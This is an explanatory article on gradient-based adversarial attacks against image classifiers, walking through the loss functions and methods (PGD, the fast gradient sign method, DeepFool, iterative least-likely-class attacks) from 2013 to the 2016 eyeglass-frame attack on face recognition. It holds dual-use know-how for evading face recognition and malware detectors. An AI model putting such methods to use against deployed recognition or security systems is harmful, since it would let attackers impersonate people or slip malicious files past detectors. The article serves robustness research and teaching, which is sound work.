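# Impersonation and dodging attacks on image classifiers by gradient descent

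## Image classifiers, losses and the attacker's two goals

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier assign it to a wrong class. The change is usually so small that a person still sees the image's original subject. In an *impersonation* attack, the attacker wants the image assigned to a particular wrong class chosen beforehand, while in a *dodging* attack any wrong class will do. The terms come from face recognition, where each class is a person and an attacker may want to pass for a specific colleague or only to avoid being recognized. Most work on image classifiers in general calls impersonation attacks *targeted* and dodging attacks *untargeted*.

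Some people use these attacks to avoid or deceive a recognition system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites the printed eyeglass frames with which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues misled face-recognition systems, either to evade detection or to pass for somebody else. Their 2016 paper also gives a formula for each goal. Researchers attack their own models to measure robustness, often reporting *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. In adversarial training, developers train the model on the altered images with their correct labels.

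### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A classifier for MNIST turns these numbers into ten raw scores called *logits*, one per digit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. A neural network computes the logits through many layers of weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions between the layers.

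The *softmax* function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total, which makes the scores add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class i. A Berkeley lecture by Kim (2026), in *ML Refresher / Softmax Regression*, works through a case with three classes, which may be called A, B and C, and logits of 1, −2 and 3. The exponentials are about 2.72, 0.14 and 20.09, and the probabilities come out at 0.118, 0.006 and 0.876. The classifier's answer is C.

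*Cross-entropy*, also called softmax loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to a stated class. In Kim's example, the loss is 0.13 if the stated class is C, 2.13 if it is A and 5.13 if it is B. Each loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, 3.13, minus the stated class's logit. The loss can approach zero but never go below it, and it has no upper limit, as Xu points out in the Georgia Tech lecture *Deep Learning*.

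Cross-entropy is used in place of a direct count of errors because the count stays flat under almost every small change, so its slope is zero and gives no direction to move in. Cross-entropy responds to every small change in the logits, but its value does not always determine the classifier's answer. A loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) means that the stated class has more than half the probability and must be the answer. With three classes, a loss above 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) means that the stated class has less than a third, so some other class is ahead. Between those values, the answer depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability.

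### Changing the weights or changing the image

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss for the correct class. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its rates of change, one for each weight, and it points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again at the new position, and repeats. The *step size*, usually written α, scales each step. The process is slow when α is small and overshoots when it is large, so Kim recommends trying several values and keeping the best.

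An attack uses the same loss, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and optimises over the image (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). The gradient with respect to the image, called the *input gradient*, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value rises.

For a linear classifier, the training gradient and the input gradient share a factor, the error, which is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry of the stated class. If C is the true class in Kim's example, the error is (0.118, 0.006, −0.124). Multiplying it by the pixel values gives the training gradient, and multiplying it by the weights gives the input gradient. An attacker who follows the input gradient uphill pushes the logit of C down and the logit of A up. B's logit has little influence on the direction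 because B's probability is close to zero. If the attacker wants the classifier to output B, the stated class becomes B and the error becomes (0.118, −0.994, 0.876). Following the input gradient downhill then pushes the logit of B up strongly and the logit of C down almost as strongly.

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute an input gradient exactly. An attack by someone who has them is a *white-box* attack, a term NIST defines broadly as full knowledge of the system. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and read the labels or scores. That attacker can estimate a gradient from many queries, or compute the altered image on a different model, called a surrogate, and rely on *transfer*, which means that the same image often fools the second model too. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture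 but not the weights. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, but studies such attacks mainly because they test a system against the worst case.

### How large a change

Without a limit on the perturbation (the change added to the image), an attacker could replace the image with a photograph of the target. Most attacks therefore set a *perturbation bound*, written ε, on the size of the change. That size depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring it.

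- The *L-infinity norm* is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a bound of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, every pixel may move by up to 8, all of them at once if the attacker likes.
- The *L2 norm* is ordinary Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them, take the root. It lets the attacker spend much of the allowance on a few pixels, at the cost of the others.

Perturbation sizes are not comparable between norms. A perturbation that changes each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by ε has an L-infinity norm of ε and an L2 norm of 28ε.

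A gradient step can move the image past the bound, and *projection* brings it back to the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity, projection clips each pixel separately. If a pixel started at 100 and ε is 8, any value above 108 becomes 108 and any value below 92 becomes 92. For L2, projection scales down the whole perturbation until its length equals ε. The result must also be a valid image. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) therefore defines the allowed set for L-infinity as the overlap of the ε-range around the original with the range from 0 to 255. With ε still 8, a pixel that started at 3 can move only between 0 and 11.

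### One rule, two signs

Gradient steps with a projection after each are known as projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. A single formula covers both of the attacker's goals. In the form given by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, it reads, with slightly simplified notation:

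$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} \pm \alpha\, g^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after t steps, α the step size, $g^{(t)}$ the normalised input gradient and Π the projection. For dodging, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true class and takes the plus sign to raise that loss. For impersonation, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target class and takes the minus sign to lower that loss. Switching from dodging to impersonation means changing both the sign and the class, because flipping the sign alone would lower the loss for the true class. The name projected gradient descent (PGD) is slightly misleading for dodging, which uses gradient ascent.

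Normalising the gradient discards its overall size and keeps its direction, in a way that depends on the norm. Under L2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length. Under L-infinity, the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a nonzero entry moves up or down by exactly α. This suits an L-infinity bound, which limits each pixel separately. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best attack would push every pixel to its limit in whichever direction helps. With a step size of 2 and a bound of 8, a pixel whose gradient sign never changes reaches its limit after four steps and stays there. Normalising also helps with dodging. When a classifier gives the true class nearly all the probability, the error described above is close to zero and so is the raw gradient, but the normalised step keeps its full length.

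*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives only the plus form, for the true class. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) puts the sign inside the objective, so the attacker always minimises. The objective uses the target-class loss for a targeted attack and minus the true-class loss for an untargeted one. It also includes the distance from the original image as a penalty, in place of a fixed bound. Two constants set the trade-off between keeping the change small and improving the loss.

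Zhang and colleagues also state the two goals as sets of acceptable answers. For impersonation, the set contains only the target class. For dodging, it contains every class except the true one, which means nine classes for MNIST and 999 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Any image that succeeds at impersonation also succeeds at dodging. But under the same bound, an attacker may be able to push some images out of their true class without being able to push them into a given target class.

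### What convexity would guarantee

Following the gradient is a local procedure. Each step depends only on the slope of the loss at the current image, so whether a series of steps ends at the best allowed image depends on the shape of the loss.

Suppose we fix all pixels but one and plot the loss against that pixel's value. If the curve is shaped like a bowl, the slope leads to the bottom from any starting point. A bowl is *convex*, which means that the straight line joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If the curve instead has two valleys of different depths, the bottom of the deeper one is the *global minimum*, the lowest value in the allowed range. The bottom of the shallower one is a *local minimum*, where no small step lowers the loss even though a lower value exists beyond the ridge between the valleys. A descent that starts on the shallower valley's side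 of the ridge stops at the local minimum. When we minimise a convex function over a convex set (one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points), every local minimum is also a global one, so descent cannot be trapped this way. The images allowed by an L2 or L-infinity bound form a convex set.

For a linear classifier the loss is convex too, because the logits are weighted sums of the pixels and cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. Impersonation is therefore a convex problem, and descent with suitable steps approaches the lowest target-class loss that the bound permits. Dodging has no such guarantee, even for a linear classifier, because the attacker maximizes a convex loss. For example, a classifier might sort one-pixel images into dark, grey and light. The loss for "grey" is lowest at some middle brightness and rises on both sides. An attacker who starts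 with a grey image slightly lighter than that point moves to the light end of the allowed range and stops, even if the loss at the dark end is higher.

Neither problem is convex when the classifier is a neural network. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but add that gradient methods still tend to work well on attacks, as they do in training. Stevinson and colleagues compared PGD perturbations with calculated ones in two-layer networks without nonlinear functions. The logits of these networks are linear in the input, so a formula gives the L2 perturbation that most raises one class's logit relative to another's. The PGD perturbations pointed in almost the calculated direction. Their average cosine similarity to the calculated perturbations was 0.97 with six classes and 0.92 with ninety, where 1 means identical directions and random directions scored about 0. The comparison covers only successful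 attacks on linear networks, so it shows that PGD can find an efficient perturbation, but not how often it fails to find one in a deep network.

Failing to find the lowest loss matters more to an evaluator than to an attacker. An attacker attempting impersonation succeeds with any allowed image whose target-class loss is below 0.69, even if a lower loss exists elsewhere within the bound. But if every run fails, the evaluator cannot tell from that alone whether the model is robust or the descent stopped in a poor local minimum.

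## 2013 to mid-2016: the first gradient attacks

### Lowering a classifier's score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented one of the earliest gradient attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They attacked classifiers that sort items such as emails or PDF files into two classes, legitimate and malicious. Earlier attacks of this kind covered linear classifiers and a limited family of others. The new attack requires only that the classifier's output has a gradient, so it also applies to neural networks. They warned that gradient descent can stop before it has fooled the classifier.

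Such a classifier computes a single score g(x), the *discriminant function*, and labels an item legitimate if the score is negative. The attacker starts from a malicious item $x^0$ and looks for the lowest score within a maximum distance:

$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

With two classes there is only one wrong class, so impersonation and dodging are the same problem. A score just below zero would already change the label, but Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a defender could undo such an attack by shifting the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore keeps lowering the score after the label has changed. The algorithm is projected gradient descent, with the gradient scaled to length one and $d_{\max}$ as the bound. It ends when the objective has practically stopped changing and not after a fixed number of steps. (Any decrease in the objective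 would satisfy the stopping test as printed, so the authors presumably meant the size of the change.)

The warning is that descent may fail in regions without training examples. Training does not shape the score there, so it can take almost any value, and descent may reach a flat area and stop while the score is still positive. If the attacker uses a surrogate, its score is also least reliable where there is little data, so an item that fools the surrogate there may not fool the real classifier.

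As a remedy, Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over n known examples of the legitimate class. The function k is largest when x coincides with an example and shrinks with distance, at a rate that h controls. Biggio and colleagues used an exponential for k. With h at 10, their value for PDF files, an example at distance 10 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 50 contributes 0.007. Because the formula subtracts the sum, each legitimate example lowers the objective around it, and gradient descent moves towards places where such examples are dense, even if g is flat. They called this the *mimicry* term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as ordinary traffic. It makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same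 score.

They illustrated the term on MNIST digits. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a model that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, on 100 images and tried to make it classify a 3 as a 7. They measured distance by the *L1 norm*, the sum of the changes to all pixels regardless of sign, and allowed a total of 5,000 grey levels. That is enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white, or to change every pixel by about 6 levels. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels, so 500 iterations could use the full 5,000. With λ at 0, the score fell quickly, and the classifier labelled an image a 7 when it barely resembled one. With λ at 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

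This was an illustration on a single image, without a success rate. It also could not test the warning about flat regions, because a linear classifier's score has the same slope everywhere. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later history of the field, describes these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but the 2013 paper specifies a linear kernel.

Biggio and colleagues did test the warning in their experiment on PDF files. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and represented each by how often certain keywords occurred in its structure. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50, because removing content tends to corrupt a file. Plain gradient descent got malicious files past linear SVMs almost every time with 5 to 10 additions. Attacks computed on a surrogate classifier trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well as those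 computed on the real one.

Neural networks seemed much more robust, but mainly because the descent stalled. For many malicious files, it stalled at the start. The networks' output, g, came from a sigmoid, a function that flattens at both ends. Its slope is proportional to g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 and about 0.001 when g is 0.999. Scaling the gradient to length one does not solve this, because where the function is flat, even a full-length step hardly changes the objective, so the algorithm stops.

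The mimicry term made the attack more successful against neural networks. It also helped against some SVMs with a nonlinear kernel, a type of classifier that gradient descent again had difficulty attacking in later years. It made the attack slower and less successful against linear SVMs, as one would expect, since plain descent already takes the best path there. According to *Wild Patterns*, Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable, contrary to what they had supposed.

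### The smallest change that reaches a chosen class

Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and looked for the best result. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed the result and looked for the smallest change. Given an image x and a target class l, they wanted the perturbation r that solves

$$\min_r\; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

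where f(x) is the label that the classifier assigns and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is an impersonation attack, since l is a particular class.

Like a count of errors, the condition on the label has no slope for descent to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the target-class loss:

$$\min_r\; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

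The constant c sets the penalty for each unit of perturbation. In a linear classifier with two classes, if the target's logit trails by 4 and each unit of movement in the best direction closes the gap by 2, the shortest successful perturbation has length 2. If c is 1.5, the best trade-off is a perturbation of length 1.45, which fails. If c is 0.2, the best length is 3.10, which succeeds but goes farther than necessary. As c approaches 1 from below, the solution approaches length 2. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly to find the right c. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c that succeeds, but when c multiplies the size of the perturbation, the largest successful c gives the smallest change.

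They solved the problem for each c with box-constrained L-BFGS, which uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. This usually gives better steps than using the current gradient alone. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

They noted that the procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks. In the two-class example it is exact. With three or more classes, even a convex loss can lead to a change slightly larger than necessary, because the loss also falls when the attacker lowers the scores of classes that aren't keeping the image out of the target's region. The shortest route to that region may not lower those scores.

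Non-convexity did not prevent the attack from working. For every network they studied and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a perturbed image that looked almost the same and that the network misclassified. They made AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, label a variety of randomly chosen images as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of 255 grey levels. (They measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel.)

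On MNIST, distortions found by an optimiser, averaging 0.058, reduced a small neural network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of images. Random search near an image would therefore rarely find the misclassified examples that the optimiser found every time.

Some of the images also fooled networks other than the one used to create them. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set and computed perturbations on one. These caused an error rate of 5.9% on the other network at their original size and 43% when enlarged to a distortion of 0.1. Random noise with the same distortion caused an error rate of 2.7%.

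Their description of the attack mixed impersonation with dodging. The formula lowers the loss for a chosen class, which is the impersonation objective, but in the abstract they say they found the perturbations by maximising the network's prediction error, which is the dodging objective.

### One step from a linear approximation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be scattered among ordinary ones as the rational numbers are among the reals, so that some lie near every point but a random draw almost never hits one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that networks behave almost linearly, and small changes to many inputs of a linear function can add up to a large change in its output. If that is right, adversarial images fill broad regions, and an attacker mainly needs the right direction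 in which to change the image, which a single gradient supplies.

Their attack follows from a linear approximation of the loss J around the original image:

$$J(x + r) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i r_i$$

where $g_i$ is the input gradient's entry for pixel i and $r_i$ the change to that pixel. Under an L-infinity bound, the attacker can maximise the sum one pixel at a time, choosing ε where $g_i$ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the *fast gradient sign method*:

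$$r = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{true}}))$$

The approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. Similarly, the output of a linear function with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m rises by εmn. For example, a colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels consists of 270,000 numbers. Suppose a wrong class's lead over the true class is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of average magnitude 0.02. Changing every number by one grey level (1/255 of the full range) in the direction of its weight's sign raises the lead by 270,000 × 0.02 / 255, or about 21, which multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong class by more than a billion.

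Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.02, such random changes typically move the lead by about 0.04. The example depends on the weights staying the same size as images get larger. If the weights shrank in proportion, the total effect would not grow.

For a two-class linear classifier, the method is exact. The loss for the true class depends on one weighted sum of the pixels and always rises in the same direction, so the attacker cannot choose the wrong direction, as can happen with three classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier (logistic regression) to tell 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

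One step was less reliable on neural networks but still effective. With the same bound, a network with *maxout* units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 87.15% with a bound of 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the logits for one digit image while increasing ε along the sign direction. The curves consisted of nearly straight pieces, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This result, though from a single image, suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than scattered points. The success of the one-step attack supports the same view, since a single step would rarely land on an isolated point.

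The sign method was also fast enough for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial images throughout. L-BFGS was too slow. Training the maxout network on images from the sign method reduced its error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The one-step attack is a dodging attack, but an appendix describes a single step towards a chosen class. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and moved it along the gradient of the probability of a class such as "airplane". On a CIFAR-10 network, one step succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. The researchers expected lower success with more classes, because a step that raises the target's logit may also raise another class's logit.

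### The nearest class boundary

The sign method changes every pixel by the full allowed amount, even when a much smaller perturbation would work. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label to any other label, so it is a dodging attack.

For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is where f(x) is zero. The shortest way there is perpendicular to the boundary, along w:

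$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

The length of this step is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of w.

With more classes, the true class has a boundary with each of the others. For each other class k, the attacker needs two quantities: the gap between the true class's logit and that of k, and the difference $w_k'$ between the gradients of the two logits. The distance to the boundary is approximately the gap divided by the length of $w_k'$. Suppose that the true class has a logit of 5, class A has 3 and class B has 1. A looks like the easier goal. But if the gradient difference has length 1 for A and 4 for B, the boundary with A is at distance 2 and the boundary with B at distance 1. DeepFool steps towards B:

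$$r = \frac{|f_B - f_{\text{true}}|}{\|w_B'\|_2^2}\, w_B'$$

If the classifier were linear, this step would land exactly on the boundary. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so the algorithm recomputes the logits and gradients at the new point and steps toward whichever boundary is now nearest. It repeats this until the label changes. Because the steps tend to converge on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. In their experiments, the algorithm needed fewer than three iterations.

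Stopping at the first change of label suits DeepFool's purpose, which was to measure how far an image is from the nearest mistake. Biggio and colleagues had rejected the same stopping point because their attacker wanted a margin of safety. The rule also limits DeepFool to dodging, because the algorithm accepts whichever wrong class it reaches first, and the nearest class may change from one iteration to the next. Fixing the class in the formula would not be enough for impersonation, because at the boundary between the true class and the target, a third class may have a higher logit than both. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, accordingly restricts DeepFool to the untargeted case.

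Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the nearest boundary at each step does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. A successful perturbation shows only that the minimum is no larger. They compared the attacks by dividing the L2 length of each perturbation by that of the image.

| Network and images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
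| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported |

The comparison puts the sign method at a disadvantage because that method works under an L-infinity bound and so spreads its change over all pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool found a separate distance for each image. When they adapted DeepFool to the L-infinity norm, its advantage shrank from a factor of five to between two and three on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Each step in that version is a sign step whose length the algorithm chooses.

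DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS was speed. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50, for perturbations of nearly the same size. The sign method took only 0.18 seconds because it computes one gradient, while DeepFool computes one for every class it considers in each iteration. *AttackBench* (2024) criticises the practice of promoting new attacks based on comparisons with unequal set-ups and different numbers of calls to the model. It gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and measures how close each comes to the best known solution.

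### Several small steps

The sign method relies on a linear approximation that holds only near the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took smaller steps and computed the gradient again after each one. Their *basic iterative method* is

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{\text{true}}))\right\}$$

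where Clip is the L-infinity projection. A later paper by Mądry and others pointed out that the method is projected gradient descent, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so that each step changed a pixel by one grey level, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the bound. A bound of 4 gives 5 steps, a bound of 8 gives 10, and a bound of 16 gives 20. Above 16, ε + 4 is smaller, so a bound of 32 gives 36 steps. A pixel that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to reach its limit, which leaves between a tenth and a fifth of the steps for corrections at these bounds. They described the choice as heuristic, intended to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed region while keeping the computation manageable.

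They also made a version for impersonation. ImageNet classifiers distinguish 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so a dodging attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more interesting mistakes, they targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability on the original image. The *iterative least-likely class method* lowers the loss for that target, using the same α and number of steps. In their example, the network classifies a dog as an airplane.

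A follow-up later that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), reports that Google's Inception v3 network correctly classified about 78% of 50,000 ImageNet images without an attack.

| Bound ε | One step towards the least likely class | Several steps away from the true class | Several steps towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
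| 4 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

Ordinary one-step dodging gave similar results to the one-step attack in the table. A larger bound barely helped, with error rates between 63% and 69% for bounds from 2 to 32. If the loss were linear over the whole allowed region, a longer step in the same direction would keep raising it, so the loss on this network is approximately linear only over short distances.

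Extra steps made little difference to dodging but a very large difference to the attack on the least likely class. The table measures both methods as dodging attacks, because it counts every misclassification as a success, even if the image did not reach the target class. The result therefore doesn't contradict the expectation that reaching one particular class is harder than reaching any of 999. Aiming at the least likely class was the better way to dodge. With ε at 8, the network still classified 26.4% of the images correctly after the basic iterative method, but only 1.8% after steps towards the least likely class. For roughly a quarter of the images, a successful perturbation existed within the bound but the basic iterative method did not find it. The order was the same on all four networks that Kurakin and colleagues compared at ε = 16, with error rates of 62–70% for the sign method,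 73–79% for the basic iterative method and 99–100% for the least-likely class method.

The number of steps also mattered for defences. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images from the one-step least-likely attack, which raised its accuracy against that attack to 74.5% at ε = 8, close to its accuracy on unmodified images. An attack that took several steps towards the least likely class cut the network's accuracy to 3.0%. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have made the network look robust.

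After they trained the network with the sign method, it correctly classified 88.7% of images attacked with the same method at ε = 8, but only 76.6% of unmodified images. They argued that a single step away from the true class leaves a simple, predictable pattern from which the network can learn to infer the label, and they called this *label leaking*. The effect disappeared when they used several steps or a single step towards another class, so they advised against testing robustness with one-step methods that use the true label.

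The one-step sign method had an advantage for an attacker without access to the model, because its images more often fooled other networks. Of the sign-method images that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16, 56% also fooled a second network of the same design trained from a different random start. The share was 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the least-likely class method. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the network used to compute them.

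Printing and photographing the images had a similar effect. Kurakin and colleagues printed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the network. They had not tried to make any of the images withstand this process. In the tests on randomly chosen images at ε = 16, it undid 12.5% of the successful sign-method attacks, 40.4% of those from the basic iterative method and 72.2% of those aimed at the least likely class. Each test used about 100 images, so the percentages are imprecise, but the three methods ranked in the same order at smaller bounds, with one near-tie.

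## October 2016: impersonation and dodging as a pair of problems

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face-recognition networks by changing the colours of eyeglass frames. They wrote impersonation and dodging as two optimisation problems with the same loss and solved both by gradient descent. They expected dodging to need smaller changes than impersonation.

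Their attack is white-box. It begins after training, so the attacker can change the network's input images but not its training data.

### Two formulas and one update rule

The network turns a face image x into a list f(x) with one entry for each person it can recognise. To measure how well this output fits a stated class c, Sharif and colleagues adopted a score from Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015), in *Deep Face Recognition*:

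$$\text{softmaxloss}(f(x), c) = -\log \frac{e^{\langle h_c, f(x)\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle h_k, f(x)\rangle}}$$

Here N is the number of classes and $h_c$ is a list with a 1 in position c and 0 everywhere else, so the inner product $\langle h_c, f(x)\rangle$ is entry c of f(x). The score is the same as the cross-entropy, though it has a different name.

For impersonation, the attacker looks for the perturbation r that minimises the loss for the target class $c_t$:

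$$\min_r\; \text{softmaxloss}(f(x+r),\, c_t)$$

For dodging, the attacker minimises the negative of the loss for the true class $c_x$, which amounts to maximising that loss:

$$\min_r\; \big(-\text{softmaxloss}(f(x+r),\, c_x)\big)$$

With both goals written as minimisations, one algorithm serves for both. It computes the gradient g of whichever objective the attacker has chosen and updates the perturbation by

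$$r \leftarrow r - \alpha g$$

The rule uses the gradient's size as well as its direction. Unlike the L-BFGS attack of 2013, the two formulas neither bound the perturbation nor penalize large changes. In most of the experiments, Sharif and colleagues instead let the attacker change only the pixels of the eyeglass frames.

They wrote that gradient descent is guaranteed to find a global minimum only when the objective is convex, but that it often finds useful solutions in practice even when it isn't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that descent with a fixed step size may fail to converge even on a convex problem. For example, x² has its minimum at 0 and a slope of 2x, so with a step size of 1, descent from x = 1 goes to −1, then back to 1, and so on forever.

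Descent can stop when the objective has practically ceased to change or after a fixed number of iterations. Sharif and colleagues fixed the number.

### Probabilities or logits

The paper defines f(x) as a list of probabilities, so the formula, taken literally, would apply softmax twice. For one of the paper's networks, which distinguishes 2,622 people, the loss would then always lie between about 6.87 and 7.87. The lower value, log(e + 2,621) − 1, occurs when the network gives the stated class a probability of 1, and the upper value, log(e + 2,621), occurs when it gives a different class a probability of 1.

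The formula must therefore be meant for logits. The software that Sharif and colleagues used for their attacks, a MATLAB toolbox called MatConvNet, supports this reading. Its softmax loss function applies softmax to its input before taking the logarithm, according to the documentation page VLFeat's *VL_NNSOFTMAXLOSS*. The page for the function that replaced it, VLFeat's *VL_NNLOSS*, lists separate losses for probabilities and raw scores.

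An attacker who implemented the printed version would have trouble with impersonation. Applying softmax twice over so many classes makes the loss almost equal to a constant minus the target's probability p. The slope of p with respect to the target's logit is p(1 − p). When p is 0.001, this slope is about 0.001, whereas the slope of the ordinary cross-entropy has a magnitude of 0.999. The first steps towards the target would therefore be about a thousand times too short.

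### The gradient in the logits

Written in terms of the logits z, the loss for a stated class s is

$$L_s = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_s$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The second term contributes −1 for the stated class and nothing for the others. So

$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial z_i} = p_i - [i = s]$$

where [i = s] is 1 if i is the stated class and 0 otherwise. This is the error from the linear classifier in the first section, but the derivation makes no assumption about how the network computes its logits. To get the input gradient, the attacker multiplies each entry by the gradient of the corresponding logit with respect to the image and adds up the results:

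$$\nabla_x L_s = \sum_i (p_i - [i = s])\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for an image. The probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network correctly chooses class 1. An attacker follows the gradient of $L_1$ uphill to dodge class 1, or the gradient of $L_3$ downhill to impersonate class 3. The table gives both directions, first for the original logits and then for an image on which the attack has succeeded, with logits of 1, 2 and 4.

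| Logits | Dodging class 1 | Impersonating class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | (−0.844, −0.114, 0.958) |
| 1, 2, 4 | (−0.958, 0.114, 0.844) | (−0.042, −0.114, 0.156) |

At the start, the impersonation gradient is about 6.5 times as long as the dodging gradient. After success, the ratio is reversed. This happens because the size of the gradient's entry for the stated class is one minus that class's probability. In dodging, the stated class is the true class, which starts with nearly all the probability, so the gradient is weak at first and grows as the attack succeeds. In impersonation, the stated class is the target, which starts with almost none, so the gradient is strong at first and fades as the target's probability rises.

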